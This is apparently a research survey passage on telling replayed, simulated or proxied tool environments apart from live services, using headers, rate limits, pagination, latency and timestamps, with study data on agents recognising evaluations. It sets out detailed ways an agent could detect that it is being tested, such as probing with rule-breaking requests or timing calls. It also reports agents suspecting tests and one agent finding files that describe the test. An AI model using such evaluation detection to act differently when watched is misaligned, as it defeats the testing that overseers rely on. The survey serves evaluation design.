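Contradictions that a cache can't explain are much stronger evidence. If the agent posts a comment, an ordinary cache has to pass the request on, so the live response will have a current date and a new identifier. A stand-in that attaches the same saved headers to everything will return 52D8 again. It will also return 52D8 for a different discussion, although a cache stores a separate copy for each address. Two 429 responses with the same identifier are just as hard to explain, because caches may not store them. (GitHub's 403 refusals don't have this protection.)

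A replay that returns each response with its recorded headers can also contradict itself if the agent changes the order of requests. Suppose one request was recorded at 15:20:44 with 4,871 requests left and another at 15:20:46 with 4,870 left. If the agent makes the later request first, the date then goes back two seconds and the remaining quota rises by one. Slightly different clocks on two servers could explain the date. A new rate-limit window could explain a higher quota, but it would restore the full quota rather than one request, and it would also change the reset time.

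These checks don't detect a careful mock, which can reproduce the live column of the table with a counter, a clock and a random number generator. Consistent headers are therefore only weak evidence of a live service, though a contradiction is still good evidence of a mock.

### Identifiers that should repeat

Some headers, such as `etag`, ought to stay the same until the data changes. An `etag` is a string that identifies one version of a response. GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* explains that a client can send it back in an `if-none-match` header. If the data has not changed, GitHub returns status 304, "Not Modified", without the data. The `etag` remains valid even though the date has changed.

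An authorized request that gets a 304 response does not count against the primary rate limit. An agent that checks a discussion this way could make three live requests and see 4,987 requests remaining each time, though the response dates would still advance.

Conditional requests also offer a simple test. If a client sends back an `etag` in the `if-none-match` header, a mock that ignores the header will return status 200 with the full data and the same `etag`, even though the matching `etag` shows that the data hasn't changed and didn't need to be sent again. GitHub also states that a different page size or filter produces a different `etag`, so a mock that always returns the same string would fail this check too. A missing `etag` is weaker evidence of a mock, because GitHub promises the header only for most endpoints.

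### Lists that change while a client reads them

GitHub's *About pagination* uses the example of requesting issues from a practice project, Spoon-Knife, which returns 30 of them. The response's `link` header contains the addresses of the previous, next, first and last pages, so a client can follow the next link until there isn't one. The client requested `/repos/octocat/Spoon-Knife/issues`, but the links begin with `/repositories/1300192/issues`. Someone writing a mock by hand could easily miss that change.

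The last page number should imply the same total whatever the page size, and in GitHub's example it does. With 30 issues per page, the last page is 515, which means between 15,421 and 15,450 issues. With two per page, it is 7,715, which means 15,429 or 15,430. However, in the accompanying text the project has "over 1600 open issues", about a tenth as many, probably because this endpoint also lists pull requests (proposed changes to the code), which GitHub's API treats as a kind of issue. An agent would be wrong to take this mismatch as proof that the service is fake.

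The contents of numbered pages shift when the list changes between requests. Suppose a client reads the open issues, newest first, and page 1 has issues 100 to 71. If someone opens issue 101 before the client requests page 2, page 2 will begin with issue 71 and the client will get it twice. If someone closes issue 90 instead, issue 70 moves up to page 1 and the client misses it. Sorting by the latest update makes this worse, because every edit can move an issue. GitHub recommends a stable order, though new and deleted items can still shift the rest.

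Cursors avoid most of this. A cursor marks a position in the list, such as "after issue 71", so a new issue at the top doesn't change the next page. Some GitHub endpoints use cursors, through the parameters `before` and `after`. On many services cursors expire, and the client has to start again.

Totals can also be uncertain. GitHub omits the link to the last page when it can't calculate it, and Gmail only estimates the number of messages, so a live total may differ from the number of items a client collects.

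In a static fixture, which is a file of fixed responses, items never move, the total is always exact, and cursors work forever unless someone programs them to expire. An unchanged list is stronger evidence of a fixture when the real list changes often. If people open three issues an hour on average, at random times, the chance of no new issue in an hour is e⁻³, or about 5%, so an unchanged list is about 20 times as likely with a fixture as with the live service. After one minute, the ratio is only 1.05. For a project that nobody has touched in a year, it stays near 1 however long the agent waits.

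Fixtures can also produce impossible sequences. If a mock ignores the page number, page 2 contains the same 30 issues as page 1, and its next link leads to page 2 again, so a client that follows the links never reaches the end. Recorded links also contain the addresses of GitHub's own servers, so an agent that follows one from a command line will leave the replay and contact the live service unless the evaluator has blocked or redirected the connection.

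Many agents will never see a page boundary, because GitHub's JavaScript library has a function that follows the links and joins all the pages into one list. The function removes the `link` headers but leaves the second copy of issue 71 in the list.

### Odd headers on a live service

The remaining quota may fall by more than one because another program is using the same token or an app is acting for the same user. An agent that sends several requests at once may receive the responses out of order, so the quota seems to rise. In their April working copy, Polli and colleagues warn that differences between successive values may be unreliable then. The quota may also jump when the agent switches from reading issues to searching, because the two have separate limits. The `x-ratelimit-resource` header would show the switch.

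Two responses sent in quick succession can have the same date, since the `Date` header is only precise to the second. Gateways, which are programs that receive requests on a service's behalf, can add their own throttling headers. The same application may therefore return different headers through different gateways, so a header that appears in only one of two responses does not prove that two different services answered.

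Some live GitHub installations have no rate limits. Companies can run GitHub's Enterprise Server themselves, and its rate limits are off by default. An agent working on a company's private code on such a server could make 10,000 requests in an hour without being refused.

A live proxy can also leave traces in these headers. Polli and colleagues' draft allows a proxy to resend a request without telling the client. Each resend uses quota, and the draft warns that the count might reveal the proxy. If an evaluator's proxy retries a failed request once, the agent receives one successful response but may find that its quota has fallen by two. Another program using the same token would have the same effect.

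## Replayed, simulated and rebuilt services compared with the originals

An evaluator who can reach the original service can measure a stand-in's accuracy directly, by sending both the same requests and comparing the responses. In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) did this with replays and LLM simulations of 14 microservices, the small programs that make up a larger application and call one another over HTTP. An online shop might have one for the cart, one for payments and one for shipping. Eleven of the 14 belong to two demonstration shops, Google's Online Boutique and Weaveworks' Sock Shop, and Zhang wrote the other three.

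The test had 110 scenarios, each a short series of requests. A stand-in passed a scenario on status codes if every code matched the original's. To pass on response shape, it also had to return the same top-level field names.

| Stand-in | Status codes | Response shape |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 62% | 16% |
| LLM with the service's source code | 99% | 99% |
| LLM without the source code | 94% | 75% |

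### How a replay tool picks a response

Replay tools such as HoverFly and WireMock first sit between the client and the service, forwarding traffic and saving each request with its response. During the test, they no longer contact the service. They compare each new request with the saved ones and return the response saved with the closest match.

A strict matching rule accepts only identical requests, so a request that contains the current time or a random identifier never matches. A loose rule ignores such details but may also ignore differences that matter. Zhang's replay groups addresses by pattern, so requests for `/orders/17` and `/orders/42` could count as the same, and a client that asks for order 42 could get order 17. The replay also keeps no state, so if a client removes an item from a cart and lists the cart again, the item may still be there.

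The 16% for response shape is surprisingly low, because a tool that returns real responses should get the field names right whenever it has a recording of the request. Missing recordings probably don't explain the whole gap, since replay matched the status codes in 81% of the scenarios whose combination of address and status appeared in the recordings. Zhang doesn't give a cause. The recordings came from OpenTelemetry, a monitoring system whose traces usually hold addresses, status codes and timings, so they may have lacked full response bodies. If so, a tool that saves whole responses would do much better.

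### A payment that nobody recorded

Sock Shop's payment service declines charges above $100, and one scenario charges $100.01. The recordings contain no declined payment, so the replay approves the charge. Online Boutique's payment service rejects American Express cards with a 400 error, but the replay returns 200 because its recordings contain only Visa payments.

Longer recordings of the same kind would not have helped, because repeating a payment below the limit gives no information about the limit. Zhang's script ran five rounds of the standard customer journey, from browsing to checkout, and produced over 1,100 traces for each of the two shops.

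Recordings of real customer traffic capture rare errors, but slowly. If a service declines one payment in 1,000, independently each time, a recording of 1,000 payments has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no declined payment. If the service has 20 different errors that are each this rare, the recording will miss about seven on average.

A replay may get a payment limit wrong even when the recording includes a refusal. Suppose a service declines charges over $100, and the recording holds an approved payment of $99 and a declined one of $250. A replay that picks the nearest amount would match a $100.01 charge to the $99 payment and approve it. This happens because the recording has only a few of the service's results and not the code that sets the limit.

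Replay's 0% score on error handling covers only the eight error scenarios in the system that Zhang wrote. On errors missing from the recordings, replay matched 60% of scenarios for Online Boutique and 50% for Sock Shop, or 32% across all three systems. Because Zhang chose scenarios that emphasize errors and edge cases, replay would probably be more accurate than its overall 62% for a client that sends only ordinary requests.

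Because the replay is missing these errors, it accepts requests from an agent that the original would reject. If the agent tries to reserve stock with an outdated version number, for example, the original returns a 409 (Conflict) and the replay returns a 200 (OK). Most tools report whether a call succeeded, so this sign of a replay often remains in the agent's context even when the harness removes the headers.

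An agent has to wait for a random 503, but it can seek out this kind of evidence by sending a request that breaks a rule it remembers. Suppose it is 95% sure that the live service has the rule, and that a replay accepts such requests two times in three, roughly as Zhang's did with unrecorded errors. A successful request would then favour the replay by about 14 to 1. The agent's uncertainty about the rule limits this ratio, because the service may have dropped the rule since the model was trained.

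### A language model that reads the source code

In Zhang's LLM simulator, the model's prompt contains up to 8,000 characters of the service's source code, up to 5,000 characters of code from the program that calls it, and a summary of the recorded traffic. The model receives each request as text and writes a status code, a body and, optionally, headers. Because the prompt includes the payment code, the model can apply the $100 limit to a charge of $100.01 that isn't in the recorded traffic.

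On the two shops, the model scored 100% on both measures when given only the source code. Without the source code, the model still got the status codes right in every error-handling scenario but often chose the wrong fields. The scores without source code are more relevant to most evaluations of agents, since Google and Slack do not publish the code behind their services.

The simulator's mistakes differ from a recording's. When the model had no source code, most of its status-code failures came from Sock Shop's user service, where it returned 200 as if a certain user account existed. That account had disappeared when the real service restarted.

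The simulator can also fail in ways the original wouldn't. If the model writes invalid JSON (the text format that most web services use for data) and its one retry also fails, the software returns a 500 error, which an agent could mistake for a live server's transient failure. The prompt holds only the last 20 exchanges, so a response might contradict one from before that. Zhang's scenarios were unlikely to reveal such contradictions because they averaged 1.7 requests each, but an agent may make dozens of calls in one session.

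The stand-ins differ more clearly in speed. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 3 seconds per request and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.5 seconds, while a static mock takes less than a millisecond. The originals completed a whole scenario in about 50 ms. The imaginary live service described earlier, with a median response time of 200 ms, would take 3 seconds or more only about once in 12,000 calls. An agent that doesn't know the service's usual speed can infer much less from a 3-second response, because a tenth of the coding agents' tool calls that Zhu and colleagues collected took 13.6 seconds or longer.

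A language model also writes its output piece by piece, so its response time should grow with the length of the response. A list of 100 e-mails would take far longer than a list of three. A live service also takes longer to return the longer list, but usually not in proportion to the amount of text.

### What the 99% leaves out

Zhang compared the stand-ins for the two shops with Python versions adapted for the study rather than with the original services, which their developers wrote in Go, C#, Java and JavaScript. Zhang concedes that Python may have made the code easier for the model to follow. The third system was custom-made, so no scenario involved a commercial service with real users. Zhang also lists rate limiting among the behaviours that the scenarios do not cover.

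The comparison also mostly left out field values. Sock Shop's payment service returns a field called `authorised`, which is false for a declined charge. Zhang doesn't report the status code of that response. If it is 200, a replay that wrongly returns `authorised` as true would pass on both measures, because the status code and the field name would be correct.

Zhang compared values in only 15 scenarios. The simulator's values matched exactly in all eight payment scenarios. In the seven product-catalogue scenarios, it returned single products correctly, but its lists had the wrong number of items. An agent could notice this in a paginated list if the stated total doesn't match the number of items on the pages.

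When *SynthTools* compared its LLM simulator with 20 programmed tools from ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark, 151 of 161 responses matched. Most of the mismatches occurred because the simulator and the programmed tools ran their checks in different orders. If a call has both an expired login and a missing field, a tool that stops at the first fault it finds may report either one. The simulator and the programmed tool could then both correctly reject the call but give different reasons. An agent could detect the difference if it knew which check the live service runs first.

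Differences like these can also affect an agent's score. In *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged whether an agent had completed its task. The judge recognized 96.7% of successful attempts when the agent used a benchmark's own tools, and 91.3% when another model simulated them. It recognized 87.5% of failed attempts in both cases. The simulated responses therefore made some correct solutions look like failures.

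### Five office services rebuilt by hand

A hand-written mock can have both rules and memory, but its programmer has to know how the original behaves. Li and colleagues captured 169 request-response pairs from real Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack accounts in March 2026 and compared their mocks with these recordings. They found 11 recurring classes of bug and fixed them all before testing any agents. The table shows eight.

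| Situation | Mock before the fix | Real service |
|---|---|---|
| The client changes something | Returns the whole object | Returns a few fields |
| A field has no value | Includes it as `null` | Omits it |
| A field has its default value | Includes it | Omits it |
| The client requests a list | Gives every item in full | Gives a shorter version of each item |
| A list is empty | Has a different shape from the real response, such as `{}` in one and `{items: []}` in the other | See left |
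| Objects of one type have subtypes, such as system labels and user labels | Gives them all the same fields | Gives each subtype its own fields |
| A change should affect other data | Applies the wrong rule | Applies the service's own rule |
| A field depends on other data | Returns a stored value | Calculates the value |

Many of these bugs make the mock more regular than the original. It's easiest to write one function that turns a message into text and use it everywhere, so the mock returns the same complete message whether a request changes a message, lists messages or fetches one. The real services have exceptions that programmers are unlikely to think of. Li and colleagues documented 65 surprising behaviours, ranging from 9 for Drive to 16 for Docs.

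The extra detail in lists can reduce the number of requests an agent needs. A Gmail mock with the list bug would return every subject line in the first response, so listing 20 e-mails by subject would take one request instead of 21.

Stored values are easier for an agent to catch. If a mock stores a label's unread count as a fixed number, the agent can read a message, check the label again and see that the count has not changed. The empty-list bug can crash an agent's script that looks for the `items` field, or hide a crash that the live service would have caused.

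Li and colleagues left two differences in place. Google Calendar omits the field that marks the user as an event's creator when someone else created the event, while the mock always includes it. The mock also serves document comments from an address under Docs, while Google serves them from one under Drive.

An agent is more likely to notice missing operations. The Slack mock covers 45 of Slack's 83 methods, and the Drive mock covers 41 of 57. If the agent calls one of the other 38 Slack methods, the mock can't return what Slack would have returned. Li and colleagues had 33 captured pairs for 62 Gmail operations, so they can't have compared more than about half of those operations with a real response.

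The 328 automated tests in ClawsBench compare the structure of responses. None of the listed checks covers headers, rate limits or delays, although the agents work from a command line and could examine all three. A mock that passes all 328 tests could still repeat a request identifier or never throttle requests.

### Errors from documentation and from the live service

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) automated much of the manual work of capturing and checking responses for apps tied to personal accounts, such as Slack and Instagram. People first wrote valid calls to the live tools. A language model then altered these calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, choosing a number outside the permitted range or combining contradictory values. A language model also wrote a Python program to stand in for each tool, using the documentation and the live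 responses.

They tested the result on 14 tools from Lark, an office suite with chat and calendars, using 50 calls with known live responses, half of which had succeeded and half failed. Before each call, they recreated the real account's state in the simulator so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a mismatch.

| Simulator built from | Valid calls rejected | Invalid calls accepted | Accuracy |
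|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 58% |
| Documentation and live responses | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 94% |

The 94% comes from only 50 calls, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 84% to 98%. But the gap between the two simulators is far too large to be due to chance.

The wording of the responses also differed. On METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two texts match, the simulator with live responses scored 0.87 and the documentation-only one scored 0.32. Wang and colleagues explain that the documentation-only simulator returned generic error messages where Lark has specific codes and formats. Documentation often leaves out how a service handles errors, so the model had to invent the messages.

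An agent that knows Lark's error codes could take a generic message as a sign of a simulator. This is weaker evidence when a tool's own code rewrites errors, because a message such as "invalid request" might then come from the tool even though the agent is calling the live Lark service.

Wang and colleagues' method also filters out transient failures, such as a valid call that times out or returns a 503. They provoked errors only with invalid input, and a second language model checked that each call had failed for the intended reason. The finished simulators therefore imitate a service that fails only when the caller makes a mistake.

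Zhang's study suggests that the form of the program matters too. In one test, a language model wrote a simulator in advance, using a format limited to conditions and responses. Although it was written with access to the source code, this simulator matched status codes in only 55% of the scenarios for Zhang's own system, and in 29% of those that depended on earlier requests. Wang and colleagues' simulators are ordinary Python programs that save changes to a file. This may explain part of their better result, but the two studies' tests are too different to compare directly.

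### Plausible timestamps

Some differences are unavoidable, and graders have to decide how to treat them. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict what a terminal, a tool or a website will return to an agent. Another language model grades each prediction by comparing it with the real response.

The grading rules require an exact match only for some content, such as the result of a calculation or a tool's error message. The version number of a preinstalled program only has to be plausible. Timestamps, process numbers, memory addresses and session tokens only need a valid format and a reasonable value. In the paper's example, a simulated process number of 42731 is as acceptable as the real 18204.

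This is reasonable for a single response, since no simulator could guess the real number. But it leaves how successive numbers relate largely unchecked. Linux normally numbers new processes in ascending order, so if an agent starts two programs in a row and gets 42731 and then 18204, each number is plausible but the order is suspicious. Timestamps four seconds apart are also suspicious if the agent waited a minute between commands.

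The rules also include a consistency score, which covers contradictions with earlier responses and, for tools, the position in a paginated list. Because the judge compares only text, it might penalize timestamps that go backwards but can't penalize a response that arrives too quickly. Each test asks for one response after a real history, so the simulator never has to stay consistent with its own earlier responses over a whole session.

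The Qwen team also tried a reward based on a judge's decision about whether a response could plausibly have come from a real environment. This reward could have penalized any sign that a response was simulated, but training barely progressed with it, because the judge's verdict was close to arbitrary when the simulated response was nearly identical to the real one.

The tests of error handling use failures with a predictable cause, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The team's training data for phone, browser and desktop tasks leaves out sessions disrupted by HTTP errors or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors). The team also removed steps in which the screen did not change, usually because the system or network was slow, since these would have taught the model to copy the previous screen. A simulator trained this way will probably change the screen after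 every tap, even though a real phone sometimes doesn't.

### The real service behind a proxy

With a live proxy, the original service produces the responses, so no one has to imitate its errors or fields. None of these studies compared a service behind a proxy with the same service reached directly, but some predictions about the five kinds of signature follow from how HTTP works.

A proxy that only forwards traffic preserves most of the live service's behavior. Real outages reach the agent as failed calls, the service enforces its own rate limits, and lists change as people add items. The extra hop makes little difference if the proxy is close to the agent. On the same machine, it might add a millisecond to a response that takes 200 ms.

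The effect is larger if the proxy is far away or inspects the traffic. If an agent in Sydney reaches a service through a proxy in Virginia, each call includes the delay between Sydney and Virginia as well as the delay between Virginia and the service. If the proxy asks a language model to approve each request, every call may take at least a second longer. The proxy can also hide the delay of opening a connection to the service, because it may keep one open between requests. The agent's first call is then hardly slower than its second.

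A caching proxy makes repeated reads faster but, like any cache, can look like a replay. Even without caching, proxies often add a `Via` header that records the extra hop, and a proxy that decompresses responses has to change their length and encoding headers.

An agent can bypass a proxy by following links in the responses, just as it can leave a replay. The evaluator can prevent this by rewriting the links, but the rewritten links will show the proxy's address. To read encrypted traffic, the proxy also has to present its own security certificate, and the agent can check who issued it.

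Filtering causes the most obvious contradictions. Suppose a proxy lets an agent read a real Gmail mailbox but blocks outgoing mail. If the proxy returns an error, that error may arrive within a millisecond and lack Google's usual format. If it falsely reports that the email was sent, the agent can check the sent folder and find nothing. The agent might then conclude that the whole mailbox is fake, even though the messages it has read are real and any deletion the filter fails to block would be permanent.

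Shared credentials can also make a live service look strange. Suppose 20 agents use the same GitHub token and each sends 300 requests an hour at a steady rate. Together they reach the hourly limit of 5,000 after 50 minutes, when each has sent 250. GitHub then refuses their requests for the last ten minutes of the hour. An agent that counts only its own requests would see the quota fall 20 times as fast as it expected, and might also find comments and files that it never created.

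## What an agent can learn about time and failures from text

Someone monitoring the network could use all of the differences described so far, but an agent works only from the text in its context, which doesn't show the pause between a call and its result. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), language models normally get no direct measure of elapsed time, only rough substitutes such as step counts, token counts, timeouts and timestamps in the prompt.

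### What survives of each signature

The table compares what happens on the network with what reaches the model. The third column generalizes from the sample tools and libraries described earlier, but harnesses differ.

| Signature | On the network | What a typical harness passes on | What the model can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency below the timeout | A delay that differs from call to call | The result | Nothing about the delay, unless the result contains a time |
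| Latency above the timeout | No response before the client gives up | An error message | That the call took at least as long as the timeout, if the message gives it |
| Transient failure | A 5xx response or broken connection, then a success | The error text, or only the success if the tool retries | An error and a later success, or just the success |
| Throttling | A 429 or 403 with quota headers and often a waiting time | The error body, sometimes with the waiting time | That a limit exists, and perhaps how long to wait |
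| Headers | Date, request identifier, remaining quota, `etag` | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Pagination | Page links in a header, or a cursor in the body | The cursor if it is in the body, or one joined list | The cursor, and any repeated items |

If a tool times out after 30 seconds, the agent sees the same text whether a response took 1 ms or 29 seconds, and an error message if it would have taken 31 seconds. In the earlier example, a single call timed at 1 ms favoured a mock by about 100 to 1. Without that timing, the agent knows only that the call finished within 30 seconds. If one live call in 1,000 takes longer than that and the mock never does, the same call favours the mock by only 1.001 to 1.

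Some results include a timestamp. When an agent posts a comment on GitHub, the response body includes the creation time, so posting two comments gives the agent two readings of the server's clock. A tool is more likely to pass on this field than a `Date` header, because the field is part of the data. If a fixture returns the same creation time for both comments, an agent could notice the repetition even if it never sees a header.

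A tool may also retry failed requests without reporting it, which hides nearly all isolated failures. If each request fails independently 1% of the time and the tool makes up to four attempts, the agent sees an error once in 100 million calls. Bursts of failures reach the agent far more often. In the earlier model, where bursts average ten failures, a request that follows a failure fails 90% of the time, so all four attempts fail in about 0.7% of calls. The errors an agent sees through such a tool therefore come mostly from outages, and a session without errors is even weaker evidence of a mock than the earlier tables suggest.

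Text preserves the order of events even when it doesn't show how long they took. The agent can still notice the random refusals described earlier, where an immediate retry succeeds despite a long stated wait, unless the harness paused before the retry. The agent can also work out elapsed time from two successive refusals. If the stated wait falls from 3,000 seconds to 2,988, 12 seconds have passed.

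Pagination cursors often remain in the text an agent sees because it needs them to request the next page. If the pages are joined into one list, the agent can still see repeated items but not missing ones.

Some faults produce no error message. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company's Slack workspace and its employees' calendars. In one experiment, the calendar tool returned an empty day whenever the start and end dates in the query were the same. The agent concluded that its user was free all day and proposed a meeting at the wrong time. An empty calendar is an ordinary result, so nothing in the text suggested a fault.

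### An agent whose messages carry timestamps

A harness can add the current time to every message. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models use such timestamps. In its dataset, TicToc, each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. For example, a user might ask for a share price that the agent has already looked up. The old price is probably good enough after five seconds, but not after an hour.

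TicToc has 76 scenarios. Cheng and colleagues classified 29 as slow to change, such as published regulations, 25 as medium, such as reservations, and 22 as fast, such as stock markets. They wrote four example conversations for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more from these. Another model and human reviewers removed the bad ones, leaving 1,864 conversations. Each has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, making 5,592 samples.

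At least five people judged each sample, choosing between a direct answer and a new tool call, with two options in between for those who were unsure. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 samples with a clear verdict, 1,112 for a new tool call and 1,904 for a direct answer. (They state the two score cut-offs the wrong way round, which is probably a slip.) The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, so these are cases that people find easy.

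The main measure is the normalized alignment rate:

NAR = ½ × (share of tool cases in which the model calls the tool + share of direct-answer cases in which it does not)

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that never calls it or decides at random.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored slightly over 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation are identical except for anything the time gap implies. With timestamps, no model exceeded 65%. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but most models just called tools more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. For example, a hypothetical model might go from calling the tool in 30% of tool cases and 25% of direct-answer cases to 50% and 40%, which would raise its score only from 52.5% to 55%.

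Stating the elapsed time directly helped little, so difficulty with subtracting times doesn't explain the low scores. The models seem to have made little use of the timestamps. The written reasoning of the six Qwen3 models included a specific timestamp in 1% to 3% of samples, and general time words such as "date" or "hour" in 9% to 16%. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models use the number of turns as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

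Telling models in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially, but did little for most of the others. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned several open models of up to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After one pass through about 65% of the samples, all of them improved greatly on scenarios they had not seen. Training can therefore reduce a model's failure to use timestamps, and an agent trained on time-sensitive tasks might become much better at noticing odd delays.

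TicToc doesn't test whether a model notices unusual tool response times. The time gaps that matter in it come before a user's question, and every tool call takes about one second, with slight random variation. Still, a model that overlooks an hour-long gap is unlikely to notice that a tool replied 200 ms too soon.

The timestamps would also have to be precise enough, and TicToc's are in whole seconds. If a harness recorded one immediately before and after each call, most calls to a mock or a fast live service would begin and end in the same second. A 200 ms call crosses into the next second 20% of the time, and a 1 ms call does so 0.1% of the time. Twenty calls that all stay within the same second are therefore about 85 times as likely with a 1 ms mock as with a 200 ms live service. If the harness adds 130 ms of overhead, the median that Zhu and colleagues found for Codex, the chances of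 crossing become 33% and 13%, and the agent would need more calls to tell the two apart. All this information would be in the context, but TicToc gives little reason to expect that an agent would deliberately do the calculation.

That study used models from 2025 and earlier, and models have changed a lot since then. Much of the work in 2026 tests whether agents can plan around time. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether a command-line agent told to work for a certain period does so. In the multi-step tasks of *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, such as running a data analysis, delays from tools and retries add uncertainty because models can't predict them. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) lists several other benchmarks, including PM-Bench, TriggerBench and ContractBench. The first two check whether an agent acts once a clock it monitors reaches the right time, and ContractBench checks whether agents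 respect the expiry of information they have observed. Acting at the right time is a different skill from noticing that a response came too quickly, although both depend on reading the clock.

### Elapsed time as a number inside the model

A harness could also supply time without writing it into the text. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal calculations of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its multiple-choice tasks describe situations in which the right action depends on elapsed time, such as deciding whether to reuse or refresh a stored result that is valid for an hour.

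The method first turns the elapsed seconds τ into 31 numbers:

χ(τ) = [sin(τ/T₁), cos(τ/T₁), …, sin(τ/T₁₅), cos(τ/T₁₅), log(1 + τ)]

The constants T₁ to T₁₅ range from two seconds to a week, so some of the sines and cosines change quickly and others slowly. These numbers then adjust the model's internal state h at each of 35 points:

h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

Here γ and β depend on χ(τ), α controls the strength of the adjustment, and ⊙ multiplies matching elements. Training starts with α at zero, so the original model is initially unchanged. Siavoshian and colleagues trained only these adjustments and some additional weights, together about 0.3% of all parameters.

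| Model and source of time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with hidden time, correct time supplied | 93% |
| Same model, time set to zero | 55% |
| Same model, time taken from another example | 33% |
| Trained with written timestamps | 99% |
| Original model without timestamps | 37% |
| Original model with timestamps | 37% |

The original model scored the same with and without timestamps, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that giving a model the time may achieve little unless it has learned to use it. After training, written timestamps were the better option. The hidden number is harder for a user or a web page to tamper with, but it doesn't give the model an independent clock. When Siavoshian and colleagues supplied the wrong time, the model chose the action that would have been right for that time in about 90% of the cases where that action was an option and differed from the correct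 one.

If a harness supplied each tool's response time in this way, an evaluator could also supply an invented one. The training examples start at ten seconds, so they don't show whether the method would help a model distinguish 1 ms from 200 ms. The model also got only 51% of the questions about a quota alone right, often choosing to keep waiting after the quota had reset. Its training had included quotas only in combination with other constraints.

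### An agent with a shell

An agent with a command line can read the machine's clock with `date`. It can also time its own requests and print the headers, which recovers most of the evidence that a typical harness removes. If a single command starts and stops the timer, the time the model spends writing doesn't affect the result.

The agent can't time every tool this way. The harness may run `list_emails` outside the shell, so the agent would have to read the clock, call the tool and read the clock again in three separate steps. The measured time then includes the time the model takes to write the tool call and the second `date` command. Suppose that writing time averages five seconds with a standard deviation of two seconds. Even if the agent knew the average exactly, it would need about 400 calls before a 200 ms difference in the tool's response time amounted to two standard errors.

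The evaluator may also control the machine's clock, but must change it with care, because an agent can compare it with the `Date` header, the creation times in response bodies and the dates of recent e-mails. If the latest e-mails are from March and the clock is set to October, the agent will find no e-mails from the last seven months. A difference of a whole number of hours is much weaker evidence of a mock, since time zones cause it on live systems too.

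A shell on an isolated machine may have no connection to the service. The agent can then read a clock but has no request to time. It may still learn something from the isolation, although companies also restrict network access for agents that do real work.

### Clocks in a simulated lunar base

A simulated world often needs its own clock because its events have to happen faster than in real time. The evaluator writes the simulated time into tool results, where even an agent without a shell can check it.

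Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. The agent works in shifts that start four simulated hours apart, and in each one it reads sensors and adjusts equipment. In early tests, agents realized that the habitat was a simulation, and their reports showed several reasons, three of which concerned time:

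- Equipment readings were zero at the start because the simulated plant had not run yet. One agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Habdank now runs the habitat for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over.
- Sensor timestamps counted from zero at the start of the simulation. Habdank replaced them with calendar dates.
- Two readings within the same shift had the same timestamp. Habdank made each tool call advance the simulated time slightly.

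Real equipment can show any of these signs. Many devices count time from when they start up, and a sensor that records once a minute will return the same timestamp twice if an agent reads it twice within that minute. But it would be very odd for every instrument in a habitat to start at zero together.

Agents also recognized placeholder crew names and the conventions of the simulator, BioSim, which began as NASA research. One agent found files describing the test. Habdank replaced the names with those of living astronauts, removed the conventions and restricted access to the files.

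After these changes, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in the agents' shift reports in only 3 of 672 episodes, and in none of the three did the agent claim to be in a simulation. Some models used such words more often in the reasoning they wrote before their reports. Grok 4.7 did so before any hostile message arrived in 54 of 72 episodes (75%), compared with 6 of 84 (7%) for Grok 4.6 with the same prompt. The three GPT-6 models ranged from 3% for Astra to 34% for Luna. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no reasoning that Habdank could search, so we don't know how often they used such words there.

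The difference isn't explained by Grok 4.7 writing more than twice as much reasoning as Grok 4.6, because it also used the words about ten times as often per character. When Habdank included only the Grok 4.6 episodes with at least as much reasoning as the Grok 4.7 episode with the least, the figure for Grok 4.6 was still 3 of 17. However, Grok 4.7 ran at its highest reasoning setting and could make more tool calls per shift, so the newer version may not be the only cause.

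The word count also doesn't show what led Grok 4.7 to this conclusion. In 52 of the 54 episodes, the first mention came in the first shift, when the agent had just begun to look around. No one lives on the moon, so the setting alone may have been enough to suggest a simulation, regardless of the clock. Some mentions may not express a belief about the setting, since an agent can also use the word "simulation" when it reasons about how the plant will behave.

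### The same clock in a simulated office

In Taraz and colleagues' workspace, four agents act for employees who must divide up tasks before a 10:00 deadline, and a fifth acts for their manager. The agents use 20 tools modelled on Slack's interface, plus tools for the calendar, task board and current time. The researchers had asked leading AI models to check the workspace's output for signs of a test, but the agents still noticed something wrong with the clock.

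A language model judged the reasoning of 350 agents from 70 runs with seven open models. It distinguished agents that thought the situation, people or data were made up for a test from those that noticed only that the environment was simulated.

| Models | Agents | Suspected a test | Noticed only a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (two models) | 100 | 71 | 3 |
| GLM (two models) | 100 | 6 | 30 |
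| Kimi (two models) | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen (one model) | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| All | 350 | 90 | 38 |

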